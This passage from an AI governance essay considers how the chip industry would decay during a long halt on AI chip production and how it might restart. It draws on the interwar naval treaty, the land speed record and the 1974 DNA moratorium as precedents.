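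There is little historical evidence for a sudden catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. It rose rapidly once drivers could buy jet engines, but did not quite return to its earlier trend. This evidence is useful but limited, because governments have rarely banned a technology, let its main ingredient improve and then lifted the ban completely.

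### Restarting after ten idle years

How much the industry would decay depends on what governments had closed. If TSMC had kept making phone chips, its engineers would still know how to run the most advanced processes, and ASML would still have customers. The industry would lack advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and experienced AI chip designers. TSMC more than quadrupled its packaging capacity in two years when demand was high, so rebuilding all three might take several years rather than a decade.

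If the leading fabs had closed too, the damage would be much worse. Staff would have retired or changed careers, machines would need parts that nobody made any longer, and small suppliers would have gone bankrupt. The established companies could still draw on their records and some former employees, so rebuilding should be easier than copying the supply chain from scratch.

The pause in battleship building between the world wars is a useful precedent. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers agreed to build almost no battleships for ten years, and Britain, the United States and Japan later extended the pause to the end of 1936. British shipyards and arms makers closed or merged for lack of orders. When Britain rearmed, it had to buy some of its armor plate from Czechoslovakia. It began its first new battleship on January 1, 1937, and took almost four years to finish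 it, compared with a little over two for HMS *Queen Elizabeth* before the First World War. The newer ship was more complicated, and Britain was at war for part of that time, but the lost capacity also caused delays.

Governments could preserve more of the chip industry by paying companies to keep records, maintain a few machines and train new staff. Permitting a small output would work better, because people would keep practicing every step. Five percent of this year's production would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year, about 3% of the existing stock. That might be enough to replace the chips that wear out.

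### Would governments restart in steps?

Governments could prevent a sudden jump by raising the production limit gradually. Suppose they allowed 3 million H100-equivalents in the first year and doubled the amount each year, provided that the latest models passed a safety review. The stock would grow from 50 million to 95 million in four years. At today's growth rate, it would pass 95 million in less than a year.

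It is less clear that they would keep to such a schedule. Each government would worry that the other was about to move faster, and companies would press for more chips. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can reveal a violation but cannot give a government a reason to stay in an agreement as leaders and the balance of power change. Plan A tries to supply such a reason by putting new American data centers in countries such as Mongolia and new Chinese ones in countries such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's data centers there without attacking the other's territory.

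AI Impacts expects the opposite problem, because temporary bans tend to outlast their deadlines. The people who won them still have influence when the bans are due to end, while the industry has lost money and staff. In 1974, for example, American scientists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They lifted the suspension the next year but replaced it with strict rules, some of which are still in force.

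That pattern comes mostly from rules within one country. Agreements between military rivals have tended not to last as long. When Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, it was already designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty allowed. A country could likewise prepare for the end of a chip halt by having finished designs and photomasks ready for the first day. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing in time if they stayed in the fabs after the halt ended, since the first chips would still take about seven months to make.
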